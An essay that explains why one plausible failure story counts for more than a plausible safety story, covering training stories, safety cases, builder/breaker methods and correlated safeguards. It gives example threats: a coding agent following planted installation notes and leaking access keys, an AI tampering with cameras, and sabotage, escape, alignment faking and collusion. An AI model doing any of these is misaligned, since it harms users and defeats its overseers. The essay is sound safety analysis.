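# Why a plausible story of AI safety proves less than a plausible story of failure

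## What are a safety story, a failure story and a disjunctive risk?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in the field often have to judge systems that do not exist yet or that nobody fully understands, so much of their reasoning takes the form of stories. A safety story is an account of why a system will not cause serious harm, and a failure story is an account of one way it could. Researchers tell both kinds when they propose a training method, and companies tell them when they decide whether to release a model. Both kinds describe a plausible sequence of events, but a safety story proves less because a system can usually go wrong in several unrelated ways, and a failure story has to describe only one of them.

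### Disjunctive and conjunctive outcomes

Water will ruin a kitchen floor if a pipe bursts, the washing-machine hose splits, the roof leaks or somebody lets the bath overflow upstairs. The ruined floor is a disjunctive outcome, meaning that any one of several events is enough to cause it. The dry floor is a conjunctive outcome, because it requires several things all to happen: the pipe holds, the hose holds, the roof holds and somebody turns off the bath tap. Calling ruin disjunctive is logically equivalent to calling dryness conjunctive, because denying "A or B or C or D" means asserting "not A and not B and not C and not D".

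A disjunctive outcome is at least as likely as its most likely cause, and a conjunctive outcome is at most as likely as its least likely condition. These limits hold without any further assumption. If the hose has a 5% chance of splitting this year, the floor has at most a 95% chance of staying dry, however good the roof is.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows the international standard ISO/IEC Guide 51 in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The perished hose is a hazard, and its splitting is a hazardous event. The looser everyday sense of "hazard", a condition or event that could lead to harm, covers both and works well enough for AI.

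A route to failure is one sequence of events from a hazard to harm, which some AI developers call a "risk pathway". For example, the hose perishes, it splits while the family is away, and nobody closes the stopcock. Each route is conjunctive because all of its events must happen for the floor to be damaged, so a long, intricate failure story can be just as improbable as a safety story of the same kind. The risk is disjunctive because any one of several routes is enough to cause the harm.

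A completeness claim is a claim to have identified every hazard or route to failure that matters. Someone makes one by saying that the pipe, the hose, the roof and the bath are the only dangers to the floor. That claim is false, because the list omits the dishwasher. A completeness claim also needs a threshold for which hazards matter. Feakins and colleagues point out that one influential framework for AI, by Joshua Clymer and others, counts only catastrophes on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only once it could do damage on that scale, and who decides. A list could be complete for catastrophes and still omit many smaller hazards.

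### Training stories

Modern AI systems get most of their behaviour from training, a process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Developers choose the data and the scoring but do not write the resulting program, so they cannot be sure it is what they wanted. In 2021 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed that anyone with a plan for building safe advanced AI should address this uncertainty with a training story.

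*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) restates and applies the idea of a training story, which has two parts. The training goal describes what the developers want the model to be doing, in terms of its internal mechanism. The training rationale explains how and why training should produce such a model.

Mechanism matters because a capable language model might be a loose collection of rules of thumb, a predictive model of the world, or a deceptive agent trying to gain power, and its fluent answers do not show which. These kinds of model can behave very differently in situations unlike their training. Hubinger's framework then evaluates each part of the story for safety and practicality.

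| | Safety | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Training goal | *Training goal alignment*: would a model that fits the description be safe to use? | *Training goal competitiveness*: could such a model do the tasks people need from it? |
| Training rationale | *Training rationale alignment*: would this training really produce such a model? | *Training rationale competitiveness*: can developers build it without much more difficulty than the alternatives? |

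In their training story, Hubinger and colleagues set the goal of a pure predictor, a model that only forecasts what data a fixed process of observation would collect. Their rationale is that training on text prediction is relatively unlikely to produce a deceptive agent, and that tools for inspecting a model's internals may be able to provide the remaining assurance. Suppose this rationale is correct, and a user asks the predictor to continue a document that another AI system probably wrote. The predictor forecasts that system's output, and the forecast may be harmful if that system is malign. Training can therefore produce exactly the model its developers described without that model being safe.

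A recent argument of this type comes with an inequality. *Conditioning Predictive Models* offers a qualitative judgement about what training is likely to produce; *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives an upper bound on the probability that it produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors within any band of similar training loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), before training has favoured any of them. This share is expected to be small because a dangerous plan would need many false assurances of safety, consistent with one another and with a cover story, across many queries or users, and a randomly initialised predictor would be unlikely to produce these by accident. C_bad measures how much training can raise the share within a band. As a hypothetical example, if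 one predictor in a million is dangerous in the worst band and training can multiply that share by at most 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

The arithmetic is simple, but a sceptic would question whether C_bad is really small. That depends on whether ordinary training pressures happen to favour dangerous predictors over harmless ones with similar scores. Both quantities also depend on the harmful event in question, so someone has to specify it before the bound has a value.

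### Safety cases

A training story is mainly about where a model comes from. Whoever decides whether to release the model also needs to know what people will use it for and what safeguards will be in place. Engineers in other industries put all this into a safety case, which the British nuclear industry formally introduced in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, defines a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in one specific setting, either during training or after deployment. It also quotes an older UK Ministry of Defence definition that requires a body of evidence.

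The usual standard is "safe enough" rather than zero risk. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), writing the argument out with an explicit structure helps developers and outsiders spot what a risk assessment has missed. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues list three parts of a safety case in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links them. They add that nobody can yet write a full and correct safety case for a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose models).

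Feakins and colleagues object that most such work on AI starts too late. Developers test a finished model, find nothing wrong and argue from those results that it is safe. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because its test flights went well. An earlier paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), already does part of what they ask. It begins with training and is close to a training story in the form of a safety case. It is a sketch because many of its details are hypothetical and depend on future research.

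The imagined system is an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than humans. The main fear is sabotage, for instance through false results. Developers send a question to the agent, which runs in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours for work that would take a human one to two weeks. The agent returns something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre.

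Its training is a game. One AI system breaks the case for an answer into smaller claims, another assigns a probability to each, and human judgement, or a simulation of it, determines the reward. The hope is that honest answers win once the game reaches equilibrium, the state in which neither player could gain by changing its policy. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has brought the players close to the game's global equilibrium.
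2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Because training continues during use, the error rate does not drift past a ceiling, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

In Hubinger's terms, the training goal is a model that answers correctly almost all the time, and claims 1 and 2 are the rationale. Claim 3 is that the model will behave in use as it did in training. Claim 4 is the reason that "almost all the time" is good enough, though only for this datacentre and these tasks.

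To support claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as damaging as an adversary could make it. They then argue that sabotage needs a minimum number of bad actions to succeed, which the agent will not reach before the reset. In a made-up example, an agent that takes 2,000 actions at an error rate of one in a thousand makes two errors on average. That leaves a wide margin if sabotage takes fifty bad actions, but none if it takes two. The calculation also fails if separate runs can coordinate, because their errors would then add up.

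The case is conjunctive because all four claims have to hold, and each rests on other claims. For example, claim 1 requires that the system has not engaged in exploration hacking, which means avoiding certain winning moves during training so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues say they do not know how to guarantee this robustly. They also list defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. One defeater is that training might settle into a poor local solution instead of reaching the equilibrium, and they have no good evidence against this possibility.

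Alongside the main argument, Buhl and colleagues make two side-claims that their lists of possible problems are complete. Claim 2 depends on an idealised debate that would consider every argument and counterargument. They discuss three things that could be wrong with it and claim that there are no further issues, which they would support with red-teaming, deliberate attempts to break the argument. For claim 4, they list three routes to harm: false research papers, malicious code that leaves with the results, and the agent's own escape. They claim that these are all the relevant routes, which they would support with threat modelling and expert input. If a fourth route exists, the developer could close all three on the list and claim 4 could still be false.

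Buhl and colleagues judge the whole argument "not strong with current techniques". They think it could help somewhat to combine it with independent arguments, for instance from tests of behaviour or from the model's internals, because a decent case might then survive flaws in each. That would make safety partly disjunctive, since one sound argument could make up for another that failed.

### A coding agent

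A simpler case, invented from end to end, has the same shape. A company trains a coding agent, an AI system that writes and changes software on its own, to work on the company's programs. Its safety story has four steps:

1. Training rewards finished work and truthful reports.
2. The model therefore learns to do the work and report truthfully.
3. Tests before release would reveal it if the model had learned something else.
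4. In use it behaves as it did in the tests.

The company concludes that the agent will cause no serious harm. Step 2 states the training goal, and the word "therefore" stands in for most of the training rationale. None of the steps is absurd, and a busy manager might well approve them.

The following failure story is also invented. An outsider publishes a free code library and writes in its installation notes that users must register by sending their project's access keys to an address. The agent needs the library, follows the notes, finishes its task and truthfully reports everything it did. Nobody reads the report until the next morning, and by then the outsider has used the keys to copy the customers' records.

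All four steps of the safety story can be true here. Training rewarded the right things, the model learned them, there was nothing else for the tests to reveal, and the agent followed installation notes in use just as it had in the tests. The mistake is in the inference from step 4 to the conclusion, where the company assumed that a diligent and truthful agent cannot be the means of serious harm. Blocking instructions of this sort would prevent this kind of failure, but not the separate one that starts at step 2, in which the model learns to please its graders instead of telling the truth.

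Why should one failure story, which may be unlikely, count for so much against a safety story in which every step looks sound? And once the company has closed every route to failure its staff can think of, how could it argue that there are no others?

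## Why can one failure story defeat a safety claim that one safety story cannot establish?

To call a system safe is to make a claim about every route: none of them leads to serious harm. To call it unsafe is to claim that at least one does. Logicians call a claim about every member of a set universal, and a claim that some member exists existential. If r stands for a route and H(r) means "r leads to serious harm", the two claims are:

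Safe: ∀r ¬H(r) (for every r, r does not lead to serious harm)

Unsafe: ∃r H(r) (there is an r that leads to serious harm)

"Safe" means "not unsafe", but the two claims need very different evidence. A single path that really leads to harm proves a system unsafe, while a single path that ends well proves very little, because "safe" is a claim about every path. The coding agent's safety story follows one path from training to use on which everything goes well, and the outsider's installation notes are on a different path.

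Most failure stories about AI describe events that have not happened, however, and it is not obvious what an invented instance can refute.

### Popper and the black swan

In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Karl Popper based his account of science on the difference between universal and singular statements. "All swans are white" is universal. No number of singular reports of white swans can prove it, but one report of a black swan contradicts it. This inference is called modus tollens: if all swans are white, then this swan is white; this swan is not white; so not all swans are white. Because experience can never prove a theory, Popper concluded that a theory is scientific if experience could refute it.

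Existential claims have the opposite problem. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* points out that failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere. Likewise, no number of days without harm can refute the claim that there is some way for an AI system to cause harm, so someone who believes the system is dangerous can keep believing it whatever the tests find. Popper therefore wanted the statements that refute theories to be more specific, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives their form as "There is an X at Y". The story about the installation notes is nearly specific enough, because anyone can give the agent such a file and watch what it does.

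Popper also conceded that nobody can refute a theory conclusively. Its defenders can say that the observation was unreliable, add a new assumption to explain it away, or change a definition. If a tester showed the company its agent sending out access keys, the company could reply that the test project was unrealistic, or that a leak of customer records is not "serious" harm. Popper answered with a rule of method that scientists should not rescue theories in this way. The rule does not settle every case, because a test project sometimes is unrealistic and somebody has to check.

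### Dijkstra's multiplier

Unlike a law of nature, which covers an unlimited number of cases, a machine may have only finitely many inputs, but even those can be too many to test. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) describes a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (whole numbers written with 27 binary digits). There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

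The machine would perform only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications in its lifetime. Its users needed every one of them to be right, because they could not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He proposed arguing from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

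The remark is a little too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on it, points out that testers can try every input when there are few enough. They can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a program that handles one member of a class correctly will handle the rest correctly, and test one member of each class. For the coding agent, this would mean proving something like "if it handles these installation notes safely, it will handle all installation notes safely", and nobody has such a proof for a large language model.

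Even a complete proof shows only that a program conforms to its specification, the written statement of what it should do. The specification may be incomplete or make a false assumption, such as that no other program is writing to the same file. If the company proved that, for every input, its agent follows the instructions in a library's documentation, the outsider would still get the keys.

The same essay points out that a little testing may find a real bug, whereas an unfinished formal proof usually achieves nothing. Similarly, an afternoon spent on one failure story can give the company something to fix, but a safety case missing one essential claim does not yet show that the system is safe.

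### "And nothing else goes wrong"

An argument is valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion. To show that an argument is invalid, a critic only has to describe a possible situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The story about the installation notes describes such a situation, because all four steps of the company's safety story hold and the customers' records are stolen anyway. An invented story, even an unlikely one, can therefore defeat an argument for safety by showing that its conclusion does not follow from its premises.

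The company was relying on a fifth premise that it never wrote down, roughly "and nothing else goes wrong". A more exact version is:

5. Every route to serious harm involves a failure of step 1, 2, 3 or 4.

With this premise the argument is valid, because if serious harm can come only from a failure of one of the four steps, and none of them fails, no serious harm will occur. Premise 5 is a completeness claim, and the story about the installation notes is now a counterexample to it. The safety story depends mostly on this premise, yet the company's evidence concerns the other four. The company could run twice as many tests of whether the agent reports truthfully and still have no better reason to believe that untruthful reports and unfinished work are the only dangers.

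A failure story also has an unstated premise that nothing intervenes. A network filter might block the agent's message, or the keys might expire before the outsider could use them. If the company has a safeguard like this and it always works, the story is false for that company. But checking the safeguards along one route takes much less work than checking premise 5, which covers every route.

Safety engineers call such a premise a side claim, and the debate-based safety case has two of this kind. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, give an example in which engineers argue that a testing process is sound because the procedure and the method of judging the results are sound, and the software they tested is the software people will use. This conclusion follows only if nothing else threatens the testing process, so Bloomfield and Rushby state this as a separate claim that needs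 its own evidence. They also require any argument that works through a list of hazards to include evidence that the list is complete and that what holds for each hazard holds for the whole.

Anyone can make a bad argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, then the conclusion is true", so writing premise 5 down does not make the agent any safer. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, and suggest that engineers who have no evidence for a side claim enter "something missing here" in its place, as a reminder that the step is unsupported. Writing the premise down helps the company by letting a reviewer see which premise to attack.

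*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that if its model makes a new type of cyberattack possible, it will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days. The developer supports this with claims about its monitoring, its procedure for revising the safety case and its emergency shutdown. All of these claims could be true and the response could still take ten days, because staff might lose time between activities. The argument also needs a side claim that staff move from each activity to the next without delay. Writing this claim down makes a reviewer much more likely to ask whether it would hold over a long weekend.

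*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) includes a completeness claim of this sort. At the top level, the developer must show that it has identified all the major areas of risk and that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable in total. Further down, the template divides cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. Developers can use past experience to list the most relevant conventional attacks, then test whether the model can help with them. Goemans and colleagues accept that developers may be unable to foresee the novel ones.

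For novel attacks, they replace the claim "we have thought of everything" with "we will notice what we did not think of, and respond effectively". The second claim is easier to believe, but it holds only if the first such attack does tolerable damage and the developer can still withdraw the model. As Goemans and colleagues note, a developer cannot take an open-source model offline once other people have copies.

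### Christiano's method

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a research method that deliberately uses failure stories. He was looking for a training algorithm that would prevent egregious misalignment, his term for an AI system strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. The algorithm had to work however the facts about neural networks turned out. In practice, that meant he could not tell any plausible story in which the algorithm led to egregious misalignment. This is a very high standard, but it allows fast work, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it would behave.

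The method is a loop:

1. Propose a training algorithm.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned system, or one that cannot compete with less safe alternatives.
3. Add detail to the story: what the model has learned, why training would produce that, and how it leads to disaster.
4. If the details contradict each other or known facts, discard the story. If they hold together, discard or repair the algorithm.
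5. If no failure story turns up, describe the algorithm more precisely, which makes it easier to attack, and return to step 2.

One of Christiano's starting points was a system that predicts what a set of cameras would show if it carried out a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the system chooses plans whose videos they would rate highly. In the failure story, the system finds a plan to take control of the cameras and show people a pleasant fiction.

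A later proposal, imitative generalization, is meant to deal with this problem. Ordinary training searches through models of the world that no human could understand. Imitative generalization would search for one that a human can understand, perhaps with help from AI assistants. The model should seem plausible to that person and let them predict the data well. The hope is that a person who understood the model could tell whether a plan involved tampering with the cameras.

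Christiano then told a failure story about imitative generalization. Suppose the AI learns to simulate the world atom by atom. It finds the place in the simulation where the computer stores the video, and reads its predictions from there. It never learns how atoms make up people or burglars. A human who wants to predict the same video will need all the facts about the atoms. Adding facts about people would make the model more complicated, and so less probable to begin with, without improving its predictions. The search will therefore select a model that leaves them out, and the human will be no closer to knowing whether the cameras can be trusted.

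Christiano looked more closely at this story and found it inconsistent. The computer is part of the world and cannot run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself, so the AI would have to use shortcuts for at least some of the world. But those shortcuts could still rely on concepts that are finer than human ones, or alien to people, which would bring back the original problem. Christiano thought this revised story could probably happen, so he went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

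The failure turned out to need only a gap between the AI's concepts and the human's, even without the atoms. A critic who found the inconsistency and looked no further would have declared the algorithm safe too early. Refuting one failure story removes one objection, but the safety claim remains unproven.

The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* presents the method as a game between a "builder", who proposes training strategies, and a "breaker", who tries to construct a case in which each one works poorly. The report's problem is how to get a model to reveal what it knows, for instance that someone has tampered with a sensor. A later public contest offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to handle every counterexample described so far, but it did not have to solve the problem in the worst case, so a new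 counterexample could still defeat it.

### What makes a failure story good enough?

Some failure stories fit every algorithm. One is that the algorithm does not work and something terrible happens. A slightly longer one is just as general: the designers overlook some circumstance, the model learns a rule that works everywhere except in that circumstance, the circumstance arises, and people die. Nothing in this story contradicts what anyone knows about the world. If it counts as plausible, the breaker wins every round and the method cannot be used to tell a good algorithm from a bad one.

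Christiano replied that a story is plausible only if there is a plausible way to fill in all its details. He was happy to start from the trivial story, but would then ask what kind of model the algorithm had produced. For the story to work, the model has to behave well on the training data and disastrously somewhere else. If a harmless model would do better on the training data, or if training would find one more easily, the story doesn't explain why training would produce the harmful one. If the story is still plausible after several such questions, he accepts it.

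Christiano admitted that the stopping point is a matter of judgement, because nobody can specify every one of a model's billions of parameters. One objection to the method is that people without his intuitions could not apply it as he does. That seems right, so the verdict that an algorithm fails depends partly on who is playing breaker. But whatever the breaker's intuitions, the trivial story is weaker than a detailed one, because it contains only the claim that some route to harm exists, which is the point in dispute. A critic can use it to remind a developer that a guarantee is unproven, but to show that the guarantee is false, the critic needs a particular route that is possible.

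If the breaker eventually runs out of stories, the builder knows only that these people, after this much effort, cannot think of a failure. This fact about the searchers does not logically imply the safety claim, which is that the system has no way to fail.

Cryptographers learned this from experience. In *Schneier's Law*, the security expert Bruce Schneier observes that anyone, even a complete amateur, can create an algorithm "that he himself can't break". In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, he describes a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own cipher. Schneier's company broke it in a day. The client repaired it, and the company broke the new version in two days. Each time, the client had presumably dealt with every weakness he knew of.

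Christiano distinguished between finding no failure story and showing that none could exist. In 2021 he estimated a 25–50% chance of finding an algorithm that appeared to work, meaning that he and his colleagues could find no plausible failure story. Even then, he hoped at best for some convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure, rather than a literal proof of safety, and he thought experiments could still reveal problems that nobody had anticipated. He also said that researchers should at that point start looking for a reason why no failure story could exist. Such a reason would directly support a universal claim. Without one, the value of the years of failed searching would depend on who searched and how.

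### Possible failures and probable ones

Christiano uses a worst-case standard, so he can reject an algorithm because of a failure that will probably never occur. Most decisions about releasing AI systems use a weaker standard. Barrett and colleagues contrast the claim that a system poses no cyber risk with the claim that the probability of harm above a certain size is at most some percentage. A possible failure contradicts the first claim but not the second, which allows that failures can happen.

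A failure story refutes a claim of low risk only if the story is probable enough. Suppose the coding agent's developers claim that it has at most a 1% chance of causing serious harm this year. A critic tells them the story about the installation notes, and everyone agrees that the chance of this happening is about 0.1%. The story refutes any claim that the agent can't cause serious harm, but the 1% claim could still be true. If they agree on 3% instead, the 1% claim is false, however unlikely the other routes to harm are.

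Stories of failure and stories of safety still differ when the claims are about probability. One route to failure with a 3% chance is enough to show that the total risk is at least 3%, but to show that the risk is at most 1%, developers need to account for every route together, including any they have not thought of.

*Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* adapts the game to probabilistic claims. In a worst-case game, the breaker may use any counterexample, however improbable. In the probabilistic version, the breaker still looks for counterexamples, but the builder may answer that one is too unlikely to matter, as long as the builder states the assumption behind that answer. For example, the company might say that its agent can install libraries only from a list its engineers have checked. The breaker would then ask how often an outsider takes over a library already on the list.

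## How much risk can remain when every step of a safety story looks sound?

Suppose the coding agent has ten separate routes to serious harm, each with a 3% chance of happening this year. A reviewer who looked into any one of them could fairly call it unlikely. But the chance that at least one happens can be much higher, depending on how the routes are related.

### Adding up the routes

Routes are independent if one of them happening has no effect on the chance of the others. In that case, the agent gets through the year without harm only if it avoids all ten, and the chance of that is 0.97 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 74%. This leaves a 26% chance of harm. For any number of independent routes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

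P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Real routes are often related. An outsider who succeeds in planting instructions in installation notes will probably try bug reports too. Even someone who knows nothing about these relationships can still put limits on the total:

largest of p₁…pₙ ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

If the sum is more than 1, the upper limit is 1. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) credits the mathematician Maurice Fréchet with proving that nobody can narrow these limits without some information about dependence. For two routes, A and B, the limits follow from the fact that the chance of A or B is the chance of A plus the chance of B, minus the chance of both. The total reaches the sum if the two never happen together, and falls to the chance of the more likely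 route if the less likely one happens only when the other does.

The total risk from the ten routes is lowest, at 3%, if all ten always happen together, perhaps because they all need the same rare condition. It is highest, at 30%, if no two ever happen in the same year. If the routes tend to happen together, the total is at most 26%, the figure for independent routes.

An analyst who found only three of the ten routes would report a risk of about 9%. Even if all three estimates and the arithmetic were correct, the report would leave out most of the risk. Someone deciding whether to release the agent could add a margin for unlisted routes, but couldn't work out from these three figures how large it should be.

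If a safety story has ten independent steps, each 97% likely to hold, the chance that they all hold is 74%. If the steps are not independent, the chance is somewhere between 70% and 97%. A manager could examine every step, correctly judge each one very likely to hold, and still face about a one-in-four chance that at least one fails.

### When the argument is wrong

An analyst can also make a mistake in the reasoning itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is really the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. To get the probability of the catastrophe itself, they add the case in which the argument is flawed. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound:

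P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the company's analysts calculate a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes serious harm this year. An outside reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that their argument is flawed and, if it is, a 2% chance of serious harm. The total is then:

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.000095 + 0.001 = 0.001095

The total risk is about 1.1 in 1,000, eleven times the figure the company calculated, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. If the company improved the agent until the same argument gave a risk of one in a million, the total would fall only to about 1 in 1,000. Checking the argument well enough to halve the chance of a flaw would nearly halve the total risk.

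Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three types. The calculation may contain a slip, as in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because a contractor's software used Imperial units and NASA's expected metric ones. The model may leave out something important. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected a yield of 4–8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Or the background theory may be inadequate. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was heating it. An incomplete list of hazards is a flaw in the model, even if all the calculations based on it are correct.

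It is hard to say how often arguments have such flaws. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers. They also cite hospital studies that suggest dose errors occur in 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. These figures are a rough guide to the reliability of a risk assessment, and an even rougher one for AI. Buhl and colleagues did not consider their own debate-based safety case strong with current techniques, and 5% would be much too low an estimate of the chance of a flaw in an argument like that.

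The most detailed example in *Probing the Improbable* is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could produce "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion for each year of operation. But the analysis had about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

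The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival so far was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. When they corrected the argument, they got a risk of less than one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original figure, and as far as anyone can tell the collider was safe.

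A flawed argument for safety does not make a system dangerous, and the estimate of total risk depends heavily on P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues admit that this is the hardest number to estimate and that for particle accelerators "we really have very little idea" of it. Even rough guesses are useful, though, because they have to be extremely low before a claim of one in a billion can stand. If the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are both 1 in 1,000, the total is already about one in a million. A value of P(X | not A) that is not tiny is easier to defend for the coding agent than for a collider, because an agent that holds access keys can plainly leak them, while nobody knows of a way for a collider to destroy the Earth that fits established physics.

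Doubt about an argument can lower a risk estimate as well as raise it, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. Their correction raises the estimates they discuss only because those are very low, so almost any other figure would be higher. If a critic calculated a 99% chance of disaster, allowing for flaws in the critic's argument would lower the estimate. The correction makes little difference to middling estimates, because a small chance of error can't move them far.

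A second argument that does not share the first one's weaknesses reduces the chance of error, though it cannot remove it. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that any black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. First, they would evaporate almost at once. Second, if they did not, black holes made by cosmic rays would keep their electric charge, which would stop them in the Earth, so the Earth's survival would be good evidence of safety. Third, if that was also wrong, black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If the company had two arguments for its agent's safety, each with a 5% chance of a flaw, the chance of a flaw in both would be only 0.25%, provided the flaws were independent.

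### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers apply the same principle to equipment and call it defence in depth. They use several safeguards, each meant to be enough by itself, so that harm requires all of them to fail. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2026) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, all ten fail 10% of the time, and a single safeguard with a 1% failure rate would be better.

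The assumption of independence therefore matters much more here than it did when adding up routes. Suppose two events have probabilities of 0.1% and 0.2%. The chance that at least one happens is between 0.2% and 0.3% however they are related, so an estimate that wrongly assumed independence could not be far off. The chance that both happen is anywhere from zero to 0.1%, and assuming independence gives 0.0002%, which could be 500 times too low. Compared with independence, the total risk is lower if ten routes to harm tend to occur together, but higher if ten safeguards tend to fail together.

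Even an unlikely shared cause can greatly increase the chance that several safeguards fail together. Suppose a company adds three safeguards to its coding agent: training not to reveal access keys, a second AI model that reads outgoing messages, and an engineer who approves new connections. Each fails 10% of the time, so if the failures were independent, all three would fail together 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that 2% of the time an attacker's request looks so much like a routine registration that all three let it through, and that their other failures are independent. The combined failure rate is then just over 2%, about twenty times as high. Adding a fourth safeguard that let the same requests through would still leave the rate at almost exactly 2%.

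In ordinary engineering, a shared cause of failure may be a fire, a flood, vibration or a bad batch from one supplier. Ferson and colleagues note that shared causes often account for more risk than random hardware failures. In software, one shared cause is that different programmers find the same things difficult.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) measured this in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They repeated a well-known experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson on whether programs written separately to the same specification also fail separately. They had AI coding agents write 48 versions of a program, using different models and programming languages, and ran them on a million random inputs. A single version failed 387 times on average. With majority voting among three versions, the average fell to 131.

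Voting cut failures by about two-thirds, and thousands of the combinations did not fail at all. But if the versions had failed independently at the average rate, two out of three would have failed on the same input less than once in the million, and voting would have cut failures more than 800-fold. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to places where the specification was especially hard or ambiguous. A clearer specification might help a great deal there, while adding more versions would help little.

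The problem is worse if AI systems also do the checking. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a process in which related models write software, review it and test it. Because the models share blind spots, the first introduces some flaws that the second overlooks and the third never tests for. The paper also cites a finding that, across many pairs of models, errors become more correlated as the models become more capable. If that continues, a company could replace both its coding agent and its monitor with models that each make fewer mistakes, but get less protection than it expected from having two.

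### Do alignment techniques share weaknesses?

Dung and Mai asked the same question about alignment techniques, methods meant to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose seven techniques:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's outputs, and training favours the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another AI system does the rating, according to written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the model will do better than its supervisor.
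- **Debate:** AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, and training then produces a stronger system that can do what the person and the helpers did together.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and alter them.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

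They then considered seven conditions that might cause a technique to fail, and judged from the existing literature which techniques each condition threatens.

| Condition | Techniques it threatens |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost or loss of performance | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI; unclear for debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
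| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; unclear for Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes bad behaviour in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing one | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
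| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

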